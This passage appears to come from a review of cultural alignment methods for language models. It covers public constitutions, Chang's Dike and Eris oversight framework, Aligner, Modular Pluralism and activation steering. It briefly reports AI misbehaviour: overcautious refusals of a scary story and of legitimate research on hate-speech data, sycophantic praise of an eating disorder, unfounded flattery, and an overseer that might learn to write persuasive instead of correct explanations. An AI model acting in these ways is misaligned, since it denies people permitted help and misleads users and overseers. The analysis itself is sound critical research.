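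The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test asks questions that a short text doesn't answer. For example, it might describe a wheelchair user and a cyclist applying for a job, then ask which of them was unqualified. A biased model would name the wheelchair user. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principles on accessibility may explain that larger improvement. The public model may also have been more likely to leave a question open, which would reduce bias scores in every category.

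The results on political opinion partly support that second explanation. Neither model leaned more toward conservatives or liberals than the other. But the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Many participants may have wanted this result, since they had asked for impartiality, and a model that withholds its opinions won't match anyone's survey answers.

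With only one model per constitution, chance is hard to rule out, and the nine bias categories are not nine independent experiments. Both models were trained with Constitutional AI, so the study shows what changed when different people wrote the principles. It can't show whether written principles work better than human choices, because it has no model that learned harmlessness through ordinary RLHF. Bai and colleagues included such models but did not test publicly written principles or cultural differences.

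### How the judge interprets a principle

People can read a constitution, object to a line and propose a change. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* counts this as an advantage over RLHF, where the values are implicit in crowdworkers' choices. But the people who write a principle don't control how the AI judge applies it.

One principle in the public constitution favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement." When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to get smarter with more data. The other model correctly answered that it did not learn from new experiences. The public constitution also contains several principles about truthfulness, but the researchers had left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Another principle favours the least scary response, and the public model refused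 a user's request for a scary story.

Other differences were more welcome. The public model explained why the moon landings were real, whereas the other model replied that it had no view. Two of the researchers designed prompts to bring out such contrasts, so these examples don't show how often the models differ.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such a model follows any specific principle. It also cites Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few general principles can produce a fairly harmless assistant but specific ones give finer control.

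A specific principle may have little influence when it is one of many. If the judge draws one of 75 principles at random for each comparison, the one on disabilities would be used in about 1.3 percent of comparisons, or about 2,400 in a run as large as Bai and colleagues'. Most of the prompts in those comparisons would have nothing to do with disability. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts chosen to suit the public constitution might have worked better. Removing the disability principle and retraining would show whether it caused the improvement in bias.

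The reward model never receives the principle behind a choice, so the principles are hidden context, as raters' groups are in ordinary RLHF. Each principle in effect counts as a vote on each answer. Anthropic's constitution has several overlapping principles about harmlessness, so harmlessness gets extra votes. The public constitution merges duplicates, so an idea gets roughly the same weight whether participants cared about it a little or a lot.

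*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, 2024) divides the work between the public and experts. In a test on mental health prompts, a public process produced objectives that at least 96 percent of Americans supported, with a margin of error of two points. Mental health experts then wrote rules for meeting those objectives. When an automated judge used the rules to rate answers, its ratings had a correlation of 0.841 with those of human experts. The method can measure whether answers meet the public's objectives, but the public is again American, and objectives with such wide support probably leave out the hardest disagreements.

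### Which faults written principles can reach

Cultural skew is the most natural problem to address with a written principle. A developer can add a principle about non-Western users in an afternoon, without recruiting new raters. The judge model must then predict what would offend a "non-western audience", which the principle treats as a single group. Those predictions depend on the model's training, which may carry an American skew like the one in Starling's reward model. An instruction to consider Jordanian views doesn't supply information about those views that the training lacked.

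*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) criticises training on both human and AI feedback. It argues that wisdom, politeness and friendliness are vague standards for harmlessness and can conflict, because people interpret these virtues differently. It also warns that such training may reduce hate speech in Western settings but work less well where developers have fewer resources. The criticism of vague standards also applies to public constitutions, since "most respectful" means different things in different places.

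Principles are less promising as a way to widen the range of a model's answers. The public constitution includes a principle that answers should acknowledge several views, but the method still trains one policy on one score. The model can also still forget what it learned earlier, because the training changes its weights.

### Anthropic's constitution in 2026

Several developers now publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, including OpenAI in its Model Spec. At Anthropic, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote the current document, *Claude’s Constitution*, with contributions from several Claude models. Unlike the lists that Huang and colleagues compared, it explains at length what Anthropic wants and why, and generally favours good judgement over strict rules.

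The document says that good values do not mean "a fixed set of 'correct' values". It asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Because Claude talks to so many people, Anthropic worries that nudging them towards Claude's own views could contribute to a "homogenization of views". The document also warns against empty validation and deliberately vague answers. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match these intentions.

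Judgement should suit cultural context better than a list of rules does. Nobody could write one tipping rule that fits every country, but a model with the relevant knowledge and good judgement wouldn't need one. Anthropic also thinks training a model on a narrow rule can have broad effects. In its example, a model trained to always recommend professional help may learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. If Anthropic is right, adding a cultural principle could change answers on unrelated subjects.

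Anthropic accepts that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. A tester can check fairly easily whether a model avoids scary stories, but would need people in Jordan and Nigeria to assess whether it shows good judgement with users there.

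## A separate oversight branch: the Dike and Eris proposal

A public constitution changes who writes the rules, but the developer still has to train them into the model. Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, proposes leaving the model unchanged and adding a separate component, an oversight branch, to judge, block or rewrite its answers. He argues that this prevents the model from losing knowledge and lets the oversight adapt to different cultures. The first claim is true in a narrow sense, but there is little evidence for the second.

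In *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment*, Chang (2025) compares RLHF to a game of Whack-A-Mole, in which developers suppress one bad behaviour and another appears. He says that telling someone to make the bed doesn't teach them to do the laundry. He wants to regulate the emotions behind a text instead, because anger and contempt can lead people to aggression. An earlier paper, *Integrating Emotional and Linguistic Models for Ethical Compliance in Large Language Models* (Chang, 2024), contains most of the method. A workshop version, *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2024), contains the comparison with government that gives the 2025 paper its title.

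### Executive, legislature and judiciary

In Chang's comparison, the language model that answers the user is the executive. Dike, named after the Greek goddess of justice, is the legislature and sets limits on acceptable language. Eris, named after the goddess of discord, is the judiciary and challenges Dike's decisions with arguments based on the cultural setting. The three have separate weights in the design, so training one leaves the others unchanged.

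The comparison to branches of government is loose. Dike does more than a legislature, because it also applies its own rules and proposes changes to each text. Eris has to oppose Dike whatever the merits of the case, so it works more like a defence lawyer than a judge. If the two can't agree, a human moderator decides.

It is also unclear how independent the two overseers are. Chang (2024) describes Eris as essentially a duplicate of Dike, conditioned to take the opposing side. Two copies of one model can argue for different conclusions and still have the same gaps in their knowledge.

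### Seven scales of emotion

Dike uses a model of emotion called Beam (Behavioral Emotion Analysis Model). Beam has seven scales, each running from −1 to +1 with five steps in between. The first goes from terror through fear, apprehension, calm, boldness and courage to heroism. The table gives the ends and midpoint of each scale, as Chang listed them in 2024.

| −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terror | Calm | Heroism |
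| Grief | Surprise | Ecstasy |
| Distrust | Acceptance | Admiration |
| Recklessness | Cautiousness | Vigilance |
| Rage | Tolerance | Tranquility |
| Loathing | Indifference | Enthusiasm |
| Distraction | Dullness | Amazement |

Chang adapted the scales from two charts of emotion by the psychologists Robert Plutchik and Klaus Scherer, and added opposites so that a program could calculate one emotion from another. Reversing the sign of despair gives joy, and multiplying despair by 0.3 gives melancholy. Halving anger from −0.6 to −0.3 gives annoyance. He also proposes adjusting the values for different languages. For example, the French word "excitation" can suggest agitation, so a scaling factor would bring it closer to the English "excitement".

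Chang calls the numbers approximate, and some placements are odd. Surprise is the midpoint between grief and ecstasy, and interest appears on two different scales. The model also leaves out pride, guilt, shame and forgiveness, because they are complex and vary between cultures. Omitting them is a sensible way to keep a first version simple, but it is awkward for a system meant to adapt to culture. Chang notes that shame is often a dominant emotion in collectivist societies.

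### From rewritten letters to behaviour vectors

Dike uses emotions to classify ways of writing, which Chang calls linguistic behaviours. For love letters he defines seven, from most negative to most positive: despair, longing, wishful, neutral, hopeful, contentment and joy. Dike learns to recognise them in four steps.

1. GPT-4 rewrites each source text in all seven ways. For example, it turned Wordsworth's poem "To My Sister" into a poem of despair. The "first mild day of March" became the "first dim day", and the redbreast mourned instead of singing.
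2. GPT-4 lists the main emotions in each rewritten text.
3. A program counts how often each emotion appears in the texts written in each way. The counts for despair form one list of numbers, or vector, the counts for longing form another, and so on.
4. To classify a new text, the program compares its emotions with the seven vectors and picks the most similar.

In an invented example with three emotions, the despair vector has 20 counts of love, 50 of sadness and 5 of hope, and the hopeful vector has 40, 10 and 45. A new letter contains love and sadness in equal amounts and no hope. Using cosine similarity, a common measure that equals 1 when two vectors have the same proportions, the letter scores 0.92 against despair and 0.58 against hopeful, so it is classified as despair. Chang doesn't say which similarity formula he used.

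The method needs no human labels, since the prompt specifies which behaviour GPT-4 should write. An administrator can also easily see from the counts that Dike classed a letter as despair because of its sadness. But the vectors describe how GPT-4 writes despair and which emotions it then identifies in the text, and people may write despair differently.

### The permitted range

A guardrail in this system is a range of permitted behaviours. Chang's example is levels 4 to 7. On the love-letter scale, that range would allow everything from neutral to joy and treat despair, longing and wishfulness as violations. Administrators can choose a different range for each topic or country.

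When a text falls outside the range, Dike proposes changes to the emotions it expresses, and Eris disputes them. The system then rewrites the text according to what the two agree on. An administrator can have the system block the text instead of rewriting it.

The weakness of this design is that emotional tone isn't the same as harm. A widow's letter about her husband's death would violate the guardrail in the example. A dangerous answer could also pass if it were cheerful. The GPT-4o update withdrawn in 2025, for example, warmly praised the hunger of someone who claimed to have an eating disorder. Sycophancy is usually pleasant in tone, so a guardrail that excludes only negative emotions would probably let most of it through.

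The 2025 paper's appendix contains a similar problem. It reprints posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech. One post insults the American politician Nancy Pelosi in obscene terms, and the annotators labelled it vulgar but not hateful. Another asks, sarcastically and without swearing, why Italy would choose a Nigerian as the face of Italian nationalism, and they labelled it hateful. A system that looked only for rage would probably mislabel both posts.

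### Twelve rounds of argument

A number called contentiousness sets how combative the two sides of the debate should be, and it starts at 90 percent. According to the 2024 paper, GPT-4 uses phrases such as "unacceptable risks" at that level and is supportive but cautious at 30 percent.

Dike and Eris first divide the decision into subtopics and make opening statements. Before each round of rebuttals, the algorithm divides contentiousness by 1.2, and the debate continues while the result is at least 10 percent. After n divisions it is

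90% / 1.2ⁿ

The first rebuttals therefore take place at 75 percent, the second at 62.5 percent and the twelfth at 10.1 percent. The next division gives 8.4 percent, which ends the rebuttals, and both sides make closing remarks. Chang reasons that fierce disagreement brings out a wide range of arguments, and that a calmer exchange then improves their quality.

A full debate takes 30 calls to a language model for one disputed text: 24 for the rebuttals and two each for the subtopics, the openings and the closings. That may be reasonable for a newspaper's moderation queue, but it is slow and expensive for a chatbot. In his conference slides, Chang instead multiplies contentiousness by 0.8 after each round, which would end the debate after ten rounds.

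The debates in the 2024 paper ended after three rounds. One was about a love letter whose writer says that she could have been an accomplished flirt but would rather lose everything to the person she loves. Dike had classed the letter as wishful, at −0.3, and GPT-4 had classed it as joyful affection, at +1. Dike argued that the letter expresses longing for something deeper than flirtation, and Eris argued that giving up flirtation is itself an act of joy. They concluded that the letter was a mixture of longing and joy.

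This reading of the letter is fair, but it doesn't determine what to do with the letter. If the permitted range runs from neutral to joy, a wishful letter violates it and a joyful one does not. The algorithm produces two sets of arguments but has no rule for turning them into a decision. The lower contentiousness also pushes both sides towards agreement, so a joint statement at the end is weak evidence that either has persuaded the other.

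### The immigration example

Chang illustrates the process with a speaker's claim that immigrants are "flooding into our country by the thousands every day" and stealing jobs from hardworking citizens. The speaker adds that more than 500,000 entered illegally the year before.

In Dike's analysis, the statement contains facts but uses aggressive language, such as "flooding" and "stealing jobs", that dehumanises immigrants. This puts it outside the guardrail. The emotions behind it are fear, hate and pride, and readers may feel fear, distrust and anger. Dike then shifts these emotions towards calm, acceptance and tolerance.

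The revised statement reports "increased immigration" and says that more than 500,000 people entered without documentation. It adds that this affects the job market and communities in complex ways and brings both challenges and opportunities. Eris gives human moderators the revision with an explanation, but Chang doesn't show the debate that should come before the revision.

The new version is calmer, but it also changes the meaning. The speaker claimed that immigrants take citizens' jobs, and the revision replaces this with a vague remark about complex effects and adds a mention of opportunities. That might be an improvement if a chatbot had written the original. But if a person had written it on a social media site, one of the settings Chang has in mind, the site would be publishing an opinion that its author doesn't hold.

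The revision also leaves the figure of 500,000 unchecked. Dike works on emotions and has no step for verifying facts, so a false number in a calm sentence would pass. Chang's slides report that the revision kept 95 percent of factual accuracy and reduced emotional toxicity by 87 percent, but don't explain how he measured either. Pride, one of the three emotions Dike detected, isn't on any of the seven scales.

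### Love letters in place of hate speech

Chang planned to test the system on hate speech, but commercial language models refused to process the datasets, so he used a public collection of 9,700 love letters and similar messages instead. He reasons that the emotional scales run in both directions, so methods that regulate extreme affection should also work on extreme hostility. That assumption needs its own test, because a love letter has no target group and nobody has to decide whether it is harmful.

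His first study compared two ways of linking behaviours to emotions. When he asked GPT-4 which emotions go with each behaviour, it matched sad behaviours with sad emotions and happy behaviours with happy ones. He then had GPT-4 rewrite 54 long letters, plus 12 famous love poems, and counted the emotions in the results. The texts expressing despair often also contained love, joy and happiness.

Chang takes this as evidence that people's feelings are more mixed than GPT-4 assumes. He points to a letter from Zelda Sayre to F. Scott Fitzgerald that moves between love, loneliness and hope. His reading of that letter is convincing, but the counts have a simpler explanation. A love letter would probably keep some love even after being rewritten to express despair. He could have separated the two explanations by applying the same method to texts about something else. Chang also set out to learn whether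 the emotion counts make a guardrail work better, but the study doesn't measure that.

### An advantage of fewer than three letters

Only the second study compares Dike's score with another system's. Chang set aside 24 letters and had Dike and GPT-4 classify them, giving GPT-4 no examples. He used the average of ratings from GPT-4, Google's Gemini and five university students as the correct answers. Dike's accuracy was 11.3 percentage points higher than GPT-4's.

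On 24 letters, 11.3 points is 2.7 letters. A single run would give a whole number, so the figure may be an average over several runs, although the paper doesn't say so. With so few letters, chance matters a great deal. If a classifier gets about half of them right, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 24) ≈ 0.20

or 20 points in either direction.

Comparing both methods on the same letters is more precise than comparing two separate samples, but the result still doesn't establish whether Dike is better. In the case most favourable to Dike, it gets three letters right that GPT-4 gets wrong, and GPT-4 gets none right that Dike gets wrong. If the two methods were equally good, three such disagreements would all favour the same method one time in four.

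The correct answers are also questionable because Chang averaged the ratings behind them. The students were told to pick the three strongest sentiments in each of 12 letters, and they found joyful affection in 11 letters and longing in nine. If one rater calls a letter joyful (+1) and another calls it longing (−0.6), the average is 0.2, and the closest category is hopeful, which neither of them chose. Averaging therefore tends to produce answers near the middle of the scale. GPT-4's answers clustered at the two ends, while Dike's were more spread out, so part of Dike's lead may come from the averaging. However, GPT-4 helped set the correct answers, which should have favoured it.

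Chang also reports the entropy of each method's answers, which measures how evenly they spread across the seven categories. Dike's entropy was 2.13 bits, GPT-4's was 1.80 and the human annotators' was 2.56. He interprets Dike's higher entropy than GPT-4's as a sign of a more effective classifier, but entropy doesn't measure accuracy. A program that picked categories at random would approach the maximum of 2.81 bits, which is higher than the human annotators' figure.

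The comparison with GPT-4 is also uneven, because Dike had dozens of rewritten texts and GPT-4 had none. To test whether the emotions help, Chang could have shown GPT-4 some of the same texts with their behaviours and asked it to classify the letters directly. If GPT-4 then did as well as Dike, the examples would explain the gain, and the seven scales would be unnecessary.

### The debate without a score

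The third study is supposed to test whether Eris makes the system more sensitive to culture and prevents excessive censorship. Chang reports no scores for it. He says the debate reduces bias and subjectivity, and that preliminary experiments confirm the system can handle ethnic terms that are neutral within a group and deeply offensive outside it. He doesn't say how many terms he tried, how often Eris was right, or who judged this.

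He also did not run a separate experiment on correcting harmful text. He cites the rewritten letters from the first study as evidence that GPT-4 can do it. Those rewrites show that GPT-4 can change a text's mood in either direction, but not that it can remove the harm from a text and keep the meaning. The immigration example suggests that the meaning can suffer.

In preliminary tests, Dike and Eris reached an impasse in about 5 percent of cases, which then went to human moderators. This is the only figure for the debate. Chang concludes that the system can handle most ethical evaluations automatically. That doesn't follow, because the impasse rate measures unresolved disagreement, and two overseers can agree on a mistake. If Eris always gave in, no case would reach a moderator. A better measure would be how often human reviewers accepted the decisions in the other 95 percent of cases.

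### What frozen weights protect

Forgetting happens because training changes a model's weights, so Dike and Eris can't cause it if they leave the main model's weights alone. This follows without an experiment, and it is an advantage over methods that train the model, including Constitutional AI.

A separate oversight branch protects only what the model still has when the branch is added. GPT-4, the model in Chang's studies, had already been through RLHF, which OpenAI had found harmed its calibration. Adding Dike can't restore what GPT-4 had already lost, so the studies tested Dike as an addition to RLHF, not a replacement for it.

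To replace RLHF with Dike and Eris, a developer would have to apply them to a model that had not been trained with RLHF. A purely pretrained model would be a poor candidate, because adjusting the emotions of a rambling answer won't make it shorter or more relevant. A model trained with SFT would be more promising, but SFT causes forgetting too, often more than reinforcement learning does. RLHF also teaches models to be helpful, and Dike has no equivalent of that because its guardrails only keep bad text out.

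Users receive the output of the whole system, after any oversight component has acted. System-level capability is the ability measured on that output, and it can fall even when the main model stays the same. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the overseer flags ten of its answers, eight of which are correct. The overseer blocks five of the ten, including four correct ones, and rewrites the other five, making one correct answer wrong. The user now gets 75 correct answers, which looks the same to them as an alignment tax of five points.

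Moving a text towards calm is more likely to introduce errors in some tasks than in others. A translation of an angry letter should be angry, and a historian who asks what a dictator said in a speech needs the hatred left in. A mathematics answer has little emotion to adjust, so Dike would probably not change it.

Chang ran into a version of this problem in his own research, when the safeguards on commercial models stopped him from using them to process hate speech for a legitimate purpose. He didn't measure the problem for Dike and Eris, and none of the three studies compares GPT-4's scores on reading, mathematics or any other ability with and without these overseers.

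Other remedies for forgetting need less computation. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF reduced the losses in OpenLLaMA-3B without adding any computation at inference. A system that needs up to 30 extra model calls for a disputed text would have to do noticeably better than weight averaging to be worth using.

### Whose culture Eris represents

Eris is best suited to addressing unresponsiveness to context, one of the three faults that critics call cultural rigidity. It receives a description of the cultural setting and has to argue from it, so its arguments should at least mention the setting. A single score from a reward model gives no opportunity to discuss it.

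In an example from Chang's slides, a user writes that it is normal for men to greet friends by kissing them on both cheeks. Dike flags the sentence as inappropriate for promoting "non-heteronormative behavior". Eris points out that the user is in France, where this greeting is common, and the system approves the sentence with a note about the culture.

The outcome is right, but the example exposes a weakness in the framework. Dike is supposed to supply universal principles, but the one it applied here was a prejudice. The sentence would be just as harmless from a user in Texas, where Eris would have had no local custom to justify an exception. When the general rule is skewed, adding exceptions for particular countries leaves everyone else with the skewed rule. The system also has to know where the user is and correctly infer that someone in France follows French customs.

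Eris can argue only from what its language model knows about a culture. Chang accepts this limit in his theory of why so few letters are enough to teach Dike. He describes a language model as an unconscious store of patterns, and the examples in a prompt as attaching meanings to patterns already there. If a pattern is missing, he says, examples can't supply it and the model needs more data. By the same reasoning, telling Eris to argue from a Jordanian point of view won't help much if the model has only a rough idea of opinion in the region, as the tests of refusals on Middle Eastern survey questions suggested.

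People from the cultures concerned didn't rate any of the results. Chang says the love letters contain cultural variation, and they do span 200 years and more than 50 authors, but he doesn't report scores by culture or where the five students came from. *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* (2025) concludes that its studies demonstrate "potential in cross-cultural contexts". Its public summary on the conference's website goes further and says AI will be able to work in a way that "understands different cultures and situations naturally". The studies don't support either statement very well, because they tested how to sort love letters by mood.

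### A comparison that open models make possible

Chang says that direct comparison with proprietary RLHF systems "is not feasible". That is true of GPT-4, since outsiders can't get the pre-RLHF version. But his paper makes claims about RLHF in general, and for years there have been open models with public checkpoints from before and after preference tuning. He cites a study that measured forgetting on one of them, OpenLLaMA-3B.

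A small version of this comparison would use two copies of an open model after SFT. One would go through RLHF, and the other would keep its weights and be paired with Dike and Eris. Researchers could then give both systems the same prompts and compare how harmful their answers are, how much ability each loses and how well each serves users in different countries. Open models would also help with the blocked datasets because researchers can run them on their own machines without a company's filters, although a model trained to refuse may still refuse.

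In the 2024 paper, Chang acknowledged that his pilot studies could not definitively prove that his modules were superior. The 2025 paper lists two limitations: complex emotions are hard to break down into basic ones, and the framework needs large-scale validation. Chang hopes to do that validation with the companies that build language models, and to test how many example letters Dike needs.

### What a separate branch makes easier

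Separating oversight from the main model has advantages that don't depend on love letters or emotion scales. A developer can change a guardrail in minutes, without retraining, and can undo a bad change just as quickly. When OpenAI found that its GPT-4o update was too flattering, it had to restore an entire earlier model. The same overseer can also work with a different main model, or with one whose weights the operator can't access. When a decision is wrong, a written debate also gives moderators more to examine than the single number a reward model produces.

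Separation also limits reward hacking, because a frozen model never trains against Dike and so can't learn to exploit Dike's mistakes. This protection weakens if the operator uses best-of-N selection to keep the answer Dike rates highest.

Chang reintroduces RLHF by proposing that moderators' feedback be used to adjust how sensitive Eris is, which he expects to reduce the number of cases that need a human. The training would change only Eris, so the main model would still be safe from forgetting, but Eris would be exposed to the faults that the framework is meant to avoid. It could learn to write explanations that moderators find convincing instead of ones that are correct. It could also absorb the views of whichever moderators are on duty and lose some cultural knowledge that makes it useful. Because fewer cases would reach the moderators, they would have less chance of noticing these problems.

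Chang acknowledges some of these dangers. He warns that the system could reinforce dominant cultural norms if the opposing agents aren't diverse enough, that people could use its map of emotions to manipulate others, and that without proper human oversight it could create a false sense of safety.

Censorship is another risk, and it grows as the rules become easier for an administrator to change. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, makes this criticism more generally and won a position paper award at ICML 2026. According to a summary in the newsletter arxiviq (2026), it examines how governments could use alignment techniques, including filters on a finished model's output, to censor and manipulate information. Chang intends Eris to guard against excessive censorship, but the administrator also controls the cultural setting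 that Eris argues from. A government that wanted to suppress angry posts about an election could set the permitted range from neutral to joy and tell Eris that the local culture values harmony.

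## Correcting a model without retraining it

Dike and Eris leave the main model's weights unchanged, but Chang compared them with few alternatives. Other researchers have built designs that also do this and tested them against alternatives. Aligner rewrites the main model's answers, Modular Pluralism gives it comments from smaller models, and activation steering changes its internal calculations while it runs. Each corrected some of the faults it was meant to fix. However, the answers sometimes got worse even though the weights were unchanged. In one experiment, steering a model towards other cultures lowered its score on a knowledge test by seven points.

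### A small model that rewrites answers

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Aligner, to improve other models' answers. It receives the user's question and the main model's answer, and writes a new version of the answer. In one example, a parent was angry that their daughter had been watching YouTube against the rules. Alpaca-7B, an early open model, advised taking away her tablet. Aligner's version acknowledged the parent's anger, suggested an honest talk and proposed a way for her to earn the tablet back.

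The researchers collected about 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, and left an answer unchanged if it was already good enough. This gave about 50,000 sets of a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c. Training minimises the average of

−log μ(y_c | y_o, x)

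where μ is the probability that Aligner gives to the corrected answer. This is ordinary SFT with the original answer added to the prompt. When the original needed no correction, the right output is a copy, so Aligner also learns when to leave an answer alone. Ji and colleagues strengthened this habit by training it only to copy at first. Copying also explains how a small model can work with a large one, since Aligner can repeat a proof from GPT-4 that it could never have written.

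They tested Aligner on 11 main models. GPT-4 and human annotators compared the answers before and after correction, and the score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, averaged over two sets of prompts designed to test safety.

| Main model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +36.6 | +58.9 |
| Claude 2 | +63.9 | +36.2 |
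| GPT-4 | +17.5 | +26.9 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | −0.7 | +3.3 |
| Average of all 11 | +21.9 | +23.8 |

The paper's abstract reports a much larger average gain in helpfulness, 68.9 percent, which appears to come from two other tests, one of empathy and one of summarising dialogues. Llama 2 70B Chat, which had already been trained with RLHF, barely improved on the safety prompts.

Some of the gains may come from longer answers, which judges often prefer. Claude 2's answers more than tripled in length on average. But Llama 2 13B Chat's answers became about a quarter shorter and still gained 17.8 points in helpfulness, so length can't explain all the gains.

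Aligner can also introduce sycophancy. When a user mentioned building a shelf from odd parts, Llama 2 70B Chat congratulated them and offered to help with any worries about stability. Aligner's version of the reply added "I'm sure your shelf will be sturdy and functional", although neither model had any evidence for this.

Ji and colleagues also measured the capability of the model and Aligner together. With the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, average scores rose by 2.9 percent on programming problems, 1.9 percent on MMLU and 5.8 percent on mathematics, which is good evidence against a large loss of capability. However, all 88 changes the paper reports on these tests and a general chat test, for two sizes of Aligner, are positive. It would be surprising if a 2-billion-parameter model really improved GPT-4's code, and the paper gives no error margins. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's score fell by 1.2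 points after correction, though the average over all the models rose by 4.0.

### Aligner against RLHF

Ji and colleagues also trained copies of Alpaca-7B with SFT, RLHF or DPO, and compared each copy's answers with the original model's answers after Aligner had corrected them. The table shows Aligner's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, for each training dataset.

| Training data | Against RLHF: helpful | Against RLHF: harmless | Against DPO: helpful | Against DPO: harmless |
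|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' corrections | +24.4 | +21.9 | +49.1 | +0.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +8.7 | +8.8 | +33.3 | +27.0 |
| Anthropic's preference data | +9.6 | +3.4 | +5.6 | +30.9 |
| UltraFeedback | +25.5 | +13.1 | +27.2 | +6.1 |

Aligner won every comparison, some by small margins. Against SFT on the researchers' own corrections, it led by 23.1 points in helpfulness and was level on harmlessness.

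The RLHF models used for comparison may have been weak. Ji and colleagues say that models trained with RLHF or DPO tended to give overcautious answers or to miss dangers. In a separate experiment, they trained Alpaca-7B on answers that Aligner had corrected. SFT raised its helpfulness by 14.0 points, but RLHF lowered it by 38.9 and DPO by 51.3. RLHF normally makes a model more helpful, as it did with InstructGPT, so a loss this large suggests a problem with the data or the settings. If the main comparison had the same problem, Aligner's true lead over RLHF would be smaller than reported.

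The comparison also did not cover forgetting. Ji and colleagues tested Aligner's effect on programming and mathematics but did not report how the RLHF copy of Alpaca-7B did on the same tests. The experiment therefore supports Aligner as a way to make answers more helpful and less harmful, but can't show how much ability it preserves compared with RLHF.

A strong main model may not need a separate corrector. Prompting GPT-4 to criticise and revise its own answers raised its helpfulness by 26.6 points, compared with 17.5 for Aligner. Aligner raised harmlessness more, by 26.9 points compared with 15.3 for self-correction.

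### Consulting models of several communities

Aligner is designed to apply one standard to every answer. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) instead describes a system meant to reduce cultural skew and widen a model's range of answers. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on news and social media posts from the political left, centre and right. Each of these community models generates comments on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three modes.

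In Overton mode, named after the Overton window (the range of views the public considers acceptable), the main model summarises all the comments in one answer. For a question about putting down an injured animal, one community model generated the comment that a vet might make a better decision than the owner, and the main model could include that point.

In steerable mode, the user asks for a particular perspective, such as that of a political party's supporters. The main model picks the comment that best fits that perspective and bases its answer on that comment.

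Distributional mode tries to match the spread of opinion in a population. The main model reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each answer option. The system then averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population:

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_k d_k

Suppose three communities make up 40, 35 and 25 percent of a population, and the main model gives "yes" a probability of 80, 30 and 60 percent, respectively, after reading each community's comments. The system's probability of "yes" is the weighted average, 57.5 percent. RLHF with a weak KL penalty could turn a majority of that size into a near certainty.

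The researchers compared the system with the main model alone, with a prompt asking for diverse values, and with a method that consults only the most suitable community model. In Overton mode, its win rate was at least 16.5 points higher than the best alternative's, whether people or GPT-4 judged the answers. But the final answer, which summarizes the community models' comments, reflected only 51.2 percent of them on average.

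To test steerable mode, the researchers asked Llama 2 13B Chat which survey answer was most common in each of several American groups. Its average accuracy rose from 44.8 to 50.8 percent. Accuracy rose nine points for groups defined by political party but did not improve for those defined by race. That makes sense because the researchers had chosen the training texts for their politics.

The results by country also depend on the choice of communities. The table gives the distance between Llama 2 13B's answers and each country's survey results, using a measure based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where lower is better. "Base" is the pretrained model and "Chat" is the version that Meta trained with RLHF.

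| Country | Base alone | Base with communities | Chat alone | Chat with communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.283 | 0.217 | 0.294 | 0.228 |
| France | 0.327 | 0.257 | 0.305 | 0.247 |
| Germany | 0.331 | 0.255 | 0.306 | 0.262 |
| Japan | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.311 | 0.282 |
| India | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.328 | 0.310 |
| Argentina | 0.309 | 0.288 | 0.299 | 0.290 |
| Nigeria | 0.274 | 0.296 | 0.324 | 0.311 |
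| Overall average | 0.329 | 0.274 | 0.322 | 0.286 |

The base model was slightly closer to Nigerian than to American opinion. Adding the community models moved it much closer to American opinion and further from Nigerian opinion. Ryan and colleagues found the same reversal after ordinary alignment. The system was built to represent more people, but it added cultural skew because its community models had learned mostly from American media.

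The remedy is to add a community model, which is easier than retraining the main one. The researchers trained one on descriptions of African cultures, and it reduced the distance from Nigerian and Kenyan opinion by 6.7 percent on average. A reduction of that size would lower the base model's distance for Nigeria from 0.296 to about 0.276, roughly what it was before the model used any community models. A single community model is also a very coarse way to represent a whole continent.

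Adding models for some communities can make the results worse for others. When the researchers combined the political and cultural models, ChatGPT's distance from world opinion fell from 0.316 to 0.300, but its error on the survey of American groups rose from 0.346 to 0.470. The researchers tested only values and opinions, so they did not measure whether the comments interfere with mathematics or reading.

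### Pushing a model across the cultural map

Activation steering can shift a language model's answers in a chosen direction by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, which are the numbers each layer produces and passes to the next as the model processes a prompt. It doesn't need a second model to write text. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) used it to change where three small instruction-tuned models fall on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map, which has a traditional–secular scale and a survival–self-expression scale.

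The researchers turned ten survey questions into 600 everyday dilemmas because models often refuse direct questions about values or give a neutral answer. For example, instead of asking how important religion is, they asked in one dilemma whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They used half of the dilemmas to find the direction and the other half to test it.

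To find the secular direction, the researchers ran the model on each dilemma twice, once followed by the secular choice and once by the traditional one. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first and averaged the differences over the dilemmas:

v = average of (secular activations − traditional activations)

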